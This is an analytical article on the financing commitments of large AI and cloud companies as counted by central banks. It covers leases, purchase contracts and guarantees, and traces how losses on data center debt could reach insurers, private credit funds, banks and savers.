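The Fed's total consists of more than $1 trillion of leases not yet commenced and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The figures run to the end of June 2026 and come from a new section of the Fed's Financial Stability Report. Lichtenberg noted that the previous five editions had no such section. The Fed warned that the amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

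Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the $3 trillion in commitments a "potential maximum nominal value", according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion, a little over a quarter of that amount, before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the debt above $800 billion by June.

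Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB's figure is also for the second quarter. Anthropic's commitments probably explain part of the $1 trillion gap between the ECB and the Fed, but the two banks also used different methods. Including Anthropic makes it easier to count the same payment twice. The Kentucky leases are an example, although they came too late for the June figures. Anthropic owes about $19 billion of rent there and Google has promised to cover it if Anthropic can't, so adding both commitments together would count the same rent twice.

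The Bank of England and the ECB both estimated about $4 trillion, but the Bank of England's figure includes debt the companies have already issued, along with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). If the hyperscalers it covers have about $800 billion of such debt, the other items total roughly $3.2 trillion, which is much closer to the Fed's count than to the ECB's.

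Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion, which The Next Web reported in October 2026, covers future spending by five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), including energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom, so its similarity to the Fed's total is partly a coincidence.

IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, put off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion, mostly for Hyperion and for Oracle's projects in Texas and Wisconsin. This figure is much smaller than the central banks' totals because it covers only the money raised through particular deals, while the central banks add up everything the companies have promised to pay over many years.

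### Why $3 trillion of promises is less than $3 trillion of debt

Suppose a company signs a 15-year lease on a data center that opens in two years, at a rent of $1 billion a year. The Fed's method counts this as $15 billion. At a discount rate of 6%, with rent due at the end of each year, the lease is worth

$1bn × [1 − (1.06)^(−15)] / 0.06 × (1.06)^(−2) = $8.6bn

today. Some of the rent may also pay for maintenance and security, which the company would have to buy even if it owned the building.

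| What the figure includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| All the rent, added up | $15.0bn |
| The same rent, discounted at 6% | $8.6bn |
| The discounted rent without the fifth that pays for services | $6.9bn |

So less than half of the $15 billion is comparable to a loan. Recorded debt needs no such adjustment because it leaves out future interest. Meta's 2065 notes are recorded as €1.5 billion of debt, although Meta will pay about €5.2 billion on them by 2065. If the Fed counted bonds the way it counts leases, it would count the €5.2 billion.

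Discounting matters less for other commitments. A $10 billion chip order payable in a year is still worth $9.4 billion today. If all the leases in the Fed's total resembled the hypothetical one, discounting them would reduce the $3 trillion by $400–500 billion.

The chip order also differs from debt in another way. A lender has already handed over its money, but the chip supplier still has to deliver. A buyer that ordered $10 billion of chips loses nothing if they are worth that much when they arrive, but it loses $6 billion if demand for AI has collapsed and they are worth only $4 billion. The count shows $10 billion in both cases. The same order is also part of the company's planned capital spending, so adding the Fed's total to a spending forecast would count those chips twice.

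A guarantee falls due only if something goes wrong, so its expected cost is usually well below its maximum. In a bad year, though, the actual cost could be higher than expected, because the same slump could trigger many guarantees at once.

At Hyperion, for example, adding Meta's first four years of rent and its guarantee to Beignet's bonds gives a total of about $68 billion for a $27 billion campus.

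### Rebuilding the Fed's total from company filings

Cape Fear Advisors went through the seven companies' filings to find out what makes up the $3 trillion. For each company, they used the accounts that closed nearest to June 30.

| | Recount | Share of recount | Fed's chart, as Cape Fear Advisors read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14tn | 36% | About $1.0tn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | 61% | About $2.07tn, with guarantees |
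| Guarantees for other companies | $0.115tn | 4% | In the line above |
| Together | $3.18tn | | About $3.07tn |

Barr's phrase "potential maximum" fits only the guarantees well. The companies will have to pay most of the other 96% even if nothing goes wrong, unless they can cancel or renegotiate. More of the total is therefore likely to be paid than the phrase suggests, but the total is also less alarming, since most of the money buys something the companies planned to use.

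The recount's sums add up, and its total is within 4% of the Fed's chart, but the two may not cover the same items. The recount has about 14% more in leases, and the Fed hasn't said exactly what it put in the second group. Some of the contracts also have little to do with AI. Alphabet's, for example, include payments for content.

The 4% depends on what counts as a guarantee for another company. Without the $43.8 billion of backstops that Alphabet has given to data center vehicles, the share falls to about 2.3%. Meta's $28 billion guarantee at Hyperion also doesn't fit the category well, because it pays out only if Meta leaves. Without both, the share is about 1.4%.

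Later deals, by contrast, raise the share. Including Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio, made in August, brings it to about 7%. Meta's El Paso guarantee in July added $13 billion, and Google's promises in Kentucky could add up to $19 billion. Together these more than double the June amount. Guarantees are still a small part of the total in each of these counts.

Outside lenders depend on the big companies for more than 4% of the total, because developers also borrow against ordinary leases and suppliers borrow against orders. A developer whose only tenant is Microsoft needs Microsoft's rent as much as TeraWulf's lenders need Google's promise.

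### Meta, Alphabet and Amazon in the count

The table combines the recount with Meta's own disclosures for other dates. The upper limits are estimates. Microsoft has the most leases that have not yet begun, at $329.1 billion, so Alphabet and Amazon must each have less. The limit on Amazon's purchase contracts is what remains of the $1.93 trillion after subtracting Alphabet's contracts, Nvidia's $279 billion and Meta's March figure.

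| | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase contracts | Guarantees, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Less than $329bn, June | $707.0bn, June | $51.4bn |
| Meta | About $350bn, September | $237.7bn in March, $454.5bn in September | $28bn |
| Amazon | Less than $329bn, June | Less than about $700bn, June | None |

Alphabet accounts for almost a quarter of the recount, even without its leases. Amazon's purchase contracts are probably far below the upper limit, because the same remainder also includes those of Microsoft, Oracle and Broadcom. Amazon gave none of the guarantees in the recount, so its part consists of promises to pay for things it will use itself.

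Meta's purchase contracts nearly doubled in six months. In September, its commitments, including leases, exceeded $800 billion, about as much as the recorded debt of all seven companies. The central banks' June figures were therefore well out of date when published.

### The Fed's count of AI debt

The Fed also measured borrowing that does appear as debt on someone's balance sheet. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to "advanced computing", about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of bonds sold by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put the outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion.

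The Fed's count includes Rule 144A securities, which large institutions can trade among themselves without SEC registration. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower sells directly to selected investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The count therefore leaves out part of private credit. The $599 billion in the article's title is a separate market estimate that uses a different definition.

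The Bank of England expects hyperscalers alone to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The deals come to a similar total, about $308 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta sold about $253 billion by December 1, Microsoft reportedly sold $25 billion, and IESE Insight lists a $30 billion sale by Oracle. More than half of the Fed's $680 billion must then come from other borrowers, such as chip companies and data center developers.

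The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of investment-grade issuance, compared with the Fed's 31%. The two percentages don't conflict, because the Bank of England counts fewer borrowers and compares them with a worldwide market.

### The comparison with 2007

The ECB drew the strongest historical parallel. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026) describes features of AI financing that recall the years before the 2008 crisis. Companies have commitments that work like debt but aren't booked as debt, and some of their revenue comes from customers they finance themselves. Bond investors may doubt the credit ratings, some loans outlast the equipment they paid for, and leverage is building up outside the banks.

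Lichtenberg illustrated the hidden commitments with Citigroup, which announced in December 2007 that it would move $49 billion of assets held by its structured investment vehicles onto its balance sheet. The vehicles had used short-term loans to buy securities that took years to mature. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the vehicles faced having to sell everything at once. Citigroup stepped in to prevent fire sales and downgrades of the vehicles' ratings.

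Hyperion's lenders can't withdraw in the same way, because they have lent until as late as 2049. If they lose confidence, the price of the bonds falls, but Beignet doesn't have to repay $27.3 billion the next month. The comparison fits weaker developers better, such as TeraWulf, whose Lake Mariner bonds fall due in 2030, long before the rent could repay them. The BIS listed refinancing pressure on vehicles as one way trouble could spread.

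Citigroup's rescue also shows why a total of contractual promises may be too low. The bank had not guaranteed most of what it took back, so a similar count in the summer of 2007 would probably have missed much of the $49 billion. A technology company could likewise help a vehicle beyond what its contract requires, to keep borrowing from the same investors. Meta would have a strong reason to do so, because S&P expects it to need outside money for years.

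In the ECB's bad scenario, AI earnings disappoint and the debt behind the buildout "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets", which would weaken the companies' credit ratings. Some of it will be recognised even if AI succeeds, because much of the $1 trillion of leases will become a liability as the buildings open over the next few years. If earnings disappoint, the companies would have less income to pay the rent and might also have to record guarantees they now carry at zero.

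### Circular deals and the telecom boom

The ECB also warned about circular financing. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measures how common it has become. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies came from other AI companies. Of the deals in which one AI company invested in another, 16.1% were between companies that also had a supply relationship, but those deals made up 46.4% of the total value. Circular financing is therefore concentrated in a few very large deals. The paper also gives ordinary business reasons for such deals, such as securing scarce chips and knowing more about a customer than outside investors do.

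Barr estimated that large cloud companies and chip designers have made more than $100 billion in equity investments in AI developers and cloud startups. The sum is small for the investors, but the recipients depend on it and will eventually need to replace it with revenue from paying customers. If they don't find enough customers, the big companies will have contracted to buy some chips and buildings that nobody needs.

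The Fed compared the cloud companies with the telecom companies that built broadband networks from 1995 onward. According to Barr, the cloud companies' cumulative capital spending and debt had not yet passed those of the telecom companies. But *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reported from the Fed's findings that investment may soon outpace the telecom boom. The Fed also noted that, at least until 2026, strong cash flows had let the cloud companies borrow less than the telecom companies for similar investment. That difference has shrunk now that free cash flow is negative at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon.

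### How worried the central banks are

Concern in BIS publications grew during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) said that risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI companies meet high expectations for earnings. It also noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* emphasized the paper's warning that hidden leverage could increase the risks. The BIS paper on "shadow borrowing" followed in March.

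The BIS's annual report in June went further, comparing the boom to the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the dotcom years (Crosman, 2026, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*). *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reported a possible credit shock on the scale of 2008. The annual report also warned that companies often disclose little about circular deals and might pledge the same asset to several lenders (Quartz, 2026). Such pledging would be worse than the double counting at Hyperion, because two lenders might each expect to be repaid from the sale of the same chips. By October 27, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) was describing long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements as a growing share of the funding.

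The central banks also gave reasons for calm. Barr was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that a fall in AI assets would have a limited direct effect on euro area banks, though it could reach them through other investors. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the British financial system had withstood repeated swings in expectations about AI earnings. 樊 reported that American companies' debt was still falling slowly relative to GDP, although it remained in the top quarter of its historical range.

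The largest companies' income is another reason. If the $3.18 trillion in the recount fell due evenly over ten years, the seven companies would pay $318 billion a year. At their third-quarter pace, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon alone generate about $470 billion a year in operating cash flow. They currently spend more than that on property and equipment, but some of this spending meets these same commitments, because it pays for chips they have already ordered. The actual payments will be uneven, with many chip orders due long before the last years of rent.

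The Fed surveyed 23 market participants in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. They cited high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complex financing, so the survey doesn't show how many were worried about commitments not booked as debt.

Barr's reassurance about limited debt is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because companies have borrowed so much in 2026. Barr also worried that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs", since investors who can't tell which company will bear a loss may sell the debt of all of them. The published totals don't show which tenants, buildings and lenders each commitment supports, so they would not help those investors much.

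## Who holds the private debt, and how losses would reach them

The Federal Reserve has named high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles as the main holders of the riskier debt and equity in data center projects, Lichtenberg reported. It has not said how much each group holds. Safer debt, such as Hyperion's A+ bonds, also goes into ordinary bond funds. Many of these holders invest money for pension funds and borrow from banks.

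Most of the available figures cover far more than AI. The life insurer figure below is from *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026).

| Holder | Whose money it invests | Known size | How a loss arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Savers who own fund shares | Pimco, roughly $20bn of Hyperion's bonds at first; BlackRock, over $3bn | The fund's price falls, usually the same day |
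| Private credit funds and business development companies | Individuals, pension funds and insurers | No separate figure for AI | The reported value falls later, and investors may have to wait to leave |
| Life insurers | Buyers of annuities and life insurance | $807bn of private, hard-to-sell bonds in 2025, in all industries | The insurer's own capital shrinks first |
| Pension funds | Workers and pensioners | No separate figure for AI | Employers pay in more, or some members get less |
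| Banks | Depositors and shareholders | Close to $1tn of exposure at the largest US bank holding companies | Shareholders lose first |

Adding up these figures would count some money twice. If a bank lends $100 million to a fund and the fund lends it to a data center, both report an exposure to the same building.

Losses reach savers most directly through bond funds. Hyperion's bonds fell from a peak of about 110 cents on the dollar to 96 by July 2026. A fund with 2% of its money in them at the peak would have lost about 0.25% of its value, which a saver would hardly notice.

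A business development company (BDC) is an American fund that lends mainly to private companies. It can legally borrow up to two dollars for every dollar its shareholders have put in, so a loss on its loans can be a much larger percentage loss for shareholders. Some BDCs trade on a stock exchange, where investors can sell their shares to someone else, though perhaps at a low price. Investors in nontraded BDCs have to ask the fund itself for their money back.

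### Why life insurers want these bonds

A life insurer that sells an annuity takes a lump sum from a saver and promises a fixed return or a regular income. It earns the difference between what its investments pay and what it promised. An insurer that promised 5% would have earned $4.4 million a year on every $1 billion invested in Meta's own long bonds, which yielded 5.44% in October 2025, and $15.8 million on Hyperion's, which yielded 6.58%.

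Private bonds can be hard to resell, but this matters less to an insurer than to a bond fund, because annuity customers usually pay a penalty for cashing in early. An insurer also knows roughly when it will have to pay, so a bond with fixed payments until 2049 suits one that owes people an income for life.

The match is worse for multiyear guaranteed annuities, which typically fix a rate for three to ten years. If many customers withdraw their money when the term ends, the insurer may have to sell a bond that still has 15 years to run. It would take a loss if yields had risen by then, even if Meta had paid all its rent.

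The bonds also need a good rating. US state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), make life insurers hold capital (assets beyond what they owe their customers) against their investments. The table uses the capital charges the NAIC adopted in 2021, before adjustments for tax and diversification.

| $1 billion of | Rating | Capital the insurer must hold |
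|---|---|---|
| Meta's own bonds | AA- | $5.2m |
| Hyperion's bonds | A+ | $6.6m |
| Oracle's own bonds | BBB- | $21.7m |
| TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bonds | BB | $45.4m |
| Ordinary shares | None | About $300m |

An insurer that bought $1 billion of Hyperion's bonds instead of Meta's own would have earned $11.4 million a year more, and its minimum capital requirement would have been only $1.4 million higher. Most insurers hold several times the minimum, but that hardly changes the comparison. The guarantee and the long lease options reassure lenders, and they also help reduce the capital an insurer needs to hold debt on the Louisiana building to about a fiftieth of what it would need for shares.

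### When one agency decides

Only S&P rated Hyperion's bonds. When two agencies rate a bond, the lower rating determines how much capital an insurer must hold against it, but with a single rating, that rating alone determines the amount. The borrower chooses and pays the agency, and a higher rating reduces the interest it owes. A higher rating also lets the insurer hold less capital, so neither has much reason to seek a second, stricter rating.

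This worry applies more to small agencies that rate a deal privately than to S&P, which published its reasons for Hyperion's rating. The El Paso bonds offer a rough check, since three agencies rated nearly the same design. Their ratings differed by only one step, and S&P's was the lowest. Agencies can still make the same mistake, especially about a kind of building that has never been through a slump.

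Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, reported in June that the NAIC was examining the credit risk of data centers and whether the ratings are accurate. Since the start of 2026, the NAIC's analysts have also been able to challenge a rating that they think is at least three steps too high. If they cut an A+ bond by three steps, the capital charge on $1 billion would rise from $6.6 million to $12.6 million, which is still only about 1.3% of the holding.

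Insurers can also use a rated note feeder to turn riskier investments into rated bonds. The feeder is a company that takes an insurer's money, puts it into a private credit fund, and gives the insurer mostly rated notes in return. A $100 million stake held directly in the fund normally requires about $30 million of capital. If the feeder instead issues the insurer $80 million of notes rated BBB and $20 million of equity, the insurer needs about $1.2 million of capital for the notes and $9 million for the equity, at the 45% charge for stakes that take the first losses. Its capital requirement falls by two thirds, although the fund holds the same loans.

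Moody's warned in October that the credit risk in these feeders is untested (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). A feeder's money can go into any kind of loan, so the warning applies to data centers only where the fund holds data center loans.

American insurers have also moved long-term obligations to reinsurers abroad and to their own subsidiaries, known as captives. Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, described concerns that state regulators can't properly oversee the opaque investments behind those obligations, or tell whether insurers have set aside enough for claims. Customers normally still have a claim on the original insurer, so if the reinsurer can't pay, the original insurer bears the loss, even though its own accounts may have shown little sign of it.

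### What the banks' $1 trillion covers

The Fed's figure of close to $1 trillion covers much more than lending to data centers. According to EconoTimes, it measures the largest US bank holding companies' exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, special purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in the financing. It would include both a credit line for Microsoft and a construction loan for a startup's only building, though the bank is far more likely to lose money on the construction loan.

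Exposure also usually includes money that a bank has promised but the borrower hasn't drawn. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated that large banks had committed around $450 billion in business loans to AI-adjacent companies in late 2025, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion. If borrowers had also drawn a third of the $1 trillion, the banks would have lent about $330 billion. The two counts cover different borrowers, so they don't show that exposure more than doubled in a year.

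Lending secured on the buildings was smaller still. The Chicago Fed cited an estimate of $14.9 billion of bank loans for data centers in the year to September 2025. It also said banks were becoming more involved and had notable exposures in some of the largest deals.

Banks also finance the private lenders that compete with them. According to the consultancy Continuum Economics, the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks had lent $497 billion to private equity and private credit by mid-2025. Continuum didn't consider this a major problem for banks worldwide and thought the Fed was more concerned about American insurers, which hold a lot of private credit.

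Some of the banks' risk may also end up with insurers. Duarte and Shaw (2026) report in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* that in October 2026 Barclays was trying to buy protection from insurers against default on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt. Under such a contract, the bank pays a regular fee and the insurer covers agreed losses if the borrower defaults. The loan can stay on the bank's books while much of the default risk moves to the insurer.

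### Why investors can't always leave a fund

Nontraded funds can't repay all their investors at once because their loans take years to come due, so many buy back at most 5% of their shares each quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund with this limit ask for $1.5 billion, the fund pays $500 million. Someone who asked for $30,000 gets $10,000 and has to ask again three months later for the rest. If everyone asked to leave every quarter, about four fifths of the shares would still be in the fund after a year.

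The limit protects investors who stay, because the fund doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry. But it can also make people more eager to leave, and lead them to request larger withdrawals than they want, as bond buyers order more than they want in a popular sale.

Blue Owl, whose funds own most of Hyperion, went further in February 2026 and ended quarterly withdrawals at Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, a nontraded BDC sold to individual investors. It said it would instead pay investors as it sold loans and borrowers repaid. To raise cash, it sold about $1.4 billion of loans from three funds at 99.7% of face value, so the fund wasn't forced to sell at a deep discount.

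Data center loans didn't cause this. The fund lent mainly to mid-sized American companies in many industries, and Blue Owl's stake in Hyperion belongs to different funds. Investors had become nervous about private credit in general, and they had seen Blue Owl propose and then drop a merger with a listed fund whose shares traded well below the value of its loans. If AI played any part, it was probably by threatening software companies that had borrowed from private lenders.

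Other funds had similar trouble. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Fed reported in May a notable rise in withdrawal requests at certain nontraded BDCs, some of which limited withdrawals amid concerns about the quality of their loans. The Fed thought the risk to the financial system was limited. 樊 reported that by November BDC prices had fallen, funds were still limiting withdrawals and investors were taking out more money than they put in. The Fed still rated funding risks as moderate.

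### A $10 billion data center that loses its tenant

Suppose a vehicle has $1 billion from its owners and $9 billion of debt at 7%. Senior lenders provided $7 billion and are paid first. Junior lenders provided the other $2 billion at a higher interest rate.

The tenant goes bankrupt and stops paying rent, so the owners' income ends at once. The vehicle keeps paying its lenders out of a reserve, but interest costs $630 million a year, and the reserve runs out after some months. The vehicle defaults and the lenders take control. They can't find a tenant who will pay close to the old rent, so they sell the building for $6 billion.

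| Billions of dollars | No guarantee | Guarantee capped at $2bn |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the building | 6 | 6 |
| Payment from the guarantor | 0 | 2 |
| **Available to lenders** | **6** | **8** |
| Owners' loss, out of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Junior lenders' loss, out of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Senior lenders' loss, out of 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor's loss | 0 | 2 |
| **Total loss** | **4** | **4** |

Without the guarantee, the lenders together lose a third of their money. With it, they lose a ninth. The total loss is $4 billion either way, because the guarantee only changes who pays. (The table leaves out legal costs and interest that the lenders miss while they look for a buyer. One year without interest would cost them another $630 million.)

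Suppose a life insurer holds a tenth of the senior debt, or $700 million. Without the guarantee, it would lose $100 million. If an agency had rated the debt A+, the insurer would have needed only $4.6 million of capital for it. A requirement smaller than the loss can still be sound, because capital charges are designed for insurers that own hundreds of bonds with mostly unrelated problems and can use all their capital to absorb one bad loss. An insurer with $5 billion of capital would lose 2% of it, and its annuity customers would still get everything they were promised.

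The assumption fails if an AI slump empties many data centers in the same year. Ten such losses would take a fifth of the insurer's capital. Customers would lose money only if the insurer failed, and even then state guarantee schemes typically cover at least $250,000 of an annuity.

A BDC can be hit much harder. Suppose it has $1 billion of loans, funded half by its investors and half by a bank, and $100 million of the loans are junior debt in this vehicle. Without the guarantee, it loses the full $100 million, a fifth of its investors' money. The bank is still safe, with $900 million of loans backing the $500 million it is owed. But the BDC now owes $1.25 for every dollar of its investors' money, up from $1, and the bank may refuse to lend it more. With the guarantee, the investors lose a tenth of their money.

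### How one failure could lead to others

Officials fear a chain of failures like the one above, but so far investors in the large deals have mainly seen lower prices. In November the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said its staff had started to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment, according to Lichtenberg.

A disappointment would probably hurt vehicles with short loans first. If a vehicle has to replace $3 billion of debt when lenders want 10% instead of 7%, it must pay another $90 million a year in interest, although the rent it collects hasn't changed. Lenders may also refuse to lend at any interest rate, so a crisis in 2030 could leave TeraWulf unable to replace its Lake Mariner bonds even if its tenant were paying on time.

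Borrowers who can't sell bonds turn to their banks. The BIS noted that banks provide funding lines to data center vehicles, so trouble at one could spread to the other. According to the Chicago Fed, AI-adjacent companies could have drawn another $300 billion from large banks. If they all drew the full amount within the same few weeks, the banks' loans to them would triple just as the quality of those loans was falling, and the banks would have less to lend to everyone else.

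Forced sales could spread losses to lenders whose own tenants are healthy. A BDC that has borrowed too much may need to sell loans to repay its bank. If it sells at 70 cents on the dollar, other funds have a reason to lower the values they report for similar loans, which may prompt their investors to leave. Downgrades can have a similar effect on insurers. A one-step cut to Hyperion's rating would add only $1.6 million to the capital an insurer needs to hold against $1 billion of its bonds, but a cut from A+ to BB would multiply the total requirement by seven and could push many insurers to sell at the same time.

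Investors may also own more of the same risk than they think. A pension fund that lends no more than 2% of its money to any one borrower could put 2% each into Meta's own bonds, Beignet's bonds for Hyperion, Sopaipilla's bonds for El Paso and part of CoreWeave's chip loan. It would be within its limit, but 8% of its money would depend largely on Meta. Its managers may not know this if they bought some of the debt through outside funds.

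Insurers that sell protection to banks could have the same problem if they already own bonds from similar projects. Chip companies could too, because some guarantee the value of chips that their customers have pledged to lenders, EconoTimes reported. A slump could cause losses on those guarantees and also reduce the companies' sales. Hidden overlaps like these would worsen the selloffs that Barr fears.

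### What would limit the damage

The European Central Bank simulated a severe global shock to private credit and found that direct losses for euro area financial institutions would be "limited", but that the wider effects would be larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB warned that private credit could become a more serious danger if exposures grew quickly and AI earnings disappointed. The simulation covered private credit as a whole, so it can't show the losses from data center debt alone.

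Banks in the United States can absorb some losses. If a tenth of the $1 trillion in the Fed's figures defaulted and the banks lost 40% of that, they would lose $40 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2025. 樊 reported that banks' capital was near its historical high, although they still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate investments. The Fed's yearly stress tests cover the largest banks' exposures.

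The best protection for most lenders is a tenant that can keep paying through a slump. In May, Pimco's analysts wrote that four of the five hyperscalers had debt barely larger than their cash, and that technology was the least indebted sector in the US, according to International Banker's *Financing the AI boom*. Pimco has an interest in this argument because it lent so much to Hyperion. The companies have also borrowed heavily since then. Forecasters in May expected the five to spend 94% of their operating cash flow on property and equipment in 2026, up from 40% in 2023, and Meta, Alphabet and Amazon exceeded that share in the third quarter. But these companies, unlike a developer with one tenant, could cut their spending on new data centers and still pay rent on the existing ones.

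An insurer with long-term funding can hold a bond through a bad year and collect the interest, while a fund that promises quarterly withdrawals may have to raise cash. Holding on helps only if the fall in price is temporary. If a data center's tenant leaves for good, waiting makes the loss larger.

Regular repayment reduces the loss itself. Suppose the vehicle in the example repays its $9 billion over 20 years in equal annual installments of about $850 million, including interest. After five years it owes $7.7 billion, and a sale for $6 billion leaves lenders $1.7 billion short. After ten years it owes just under $6 billion, so the same sale repays them in full without any guarantee. Lenders therefore risk the most in the early years, before much of the debt is repaid. Hyperion's lenders receive only interest until the campus opens in 2029, so repayment of their principal hasn't begun.
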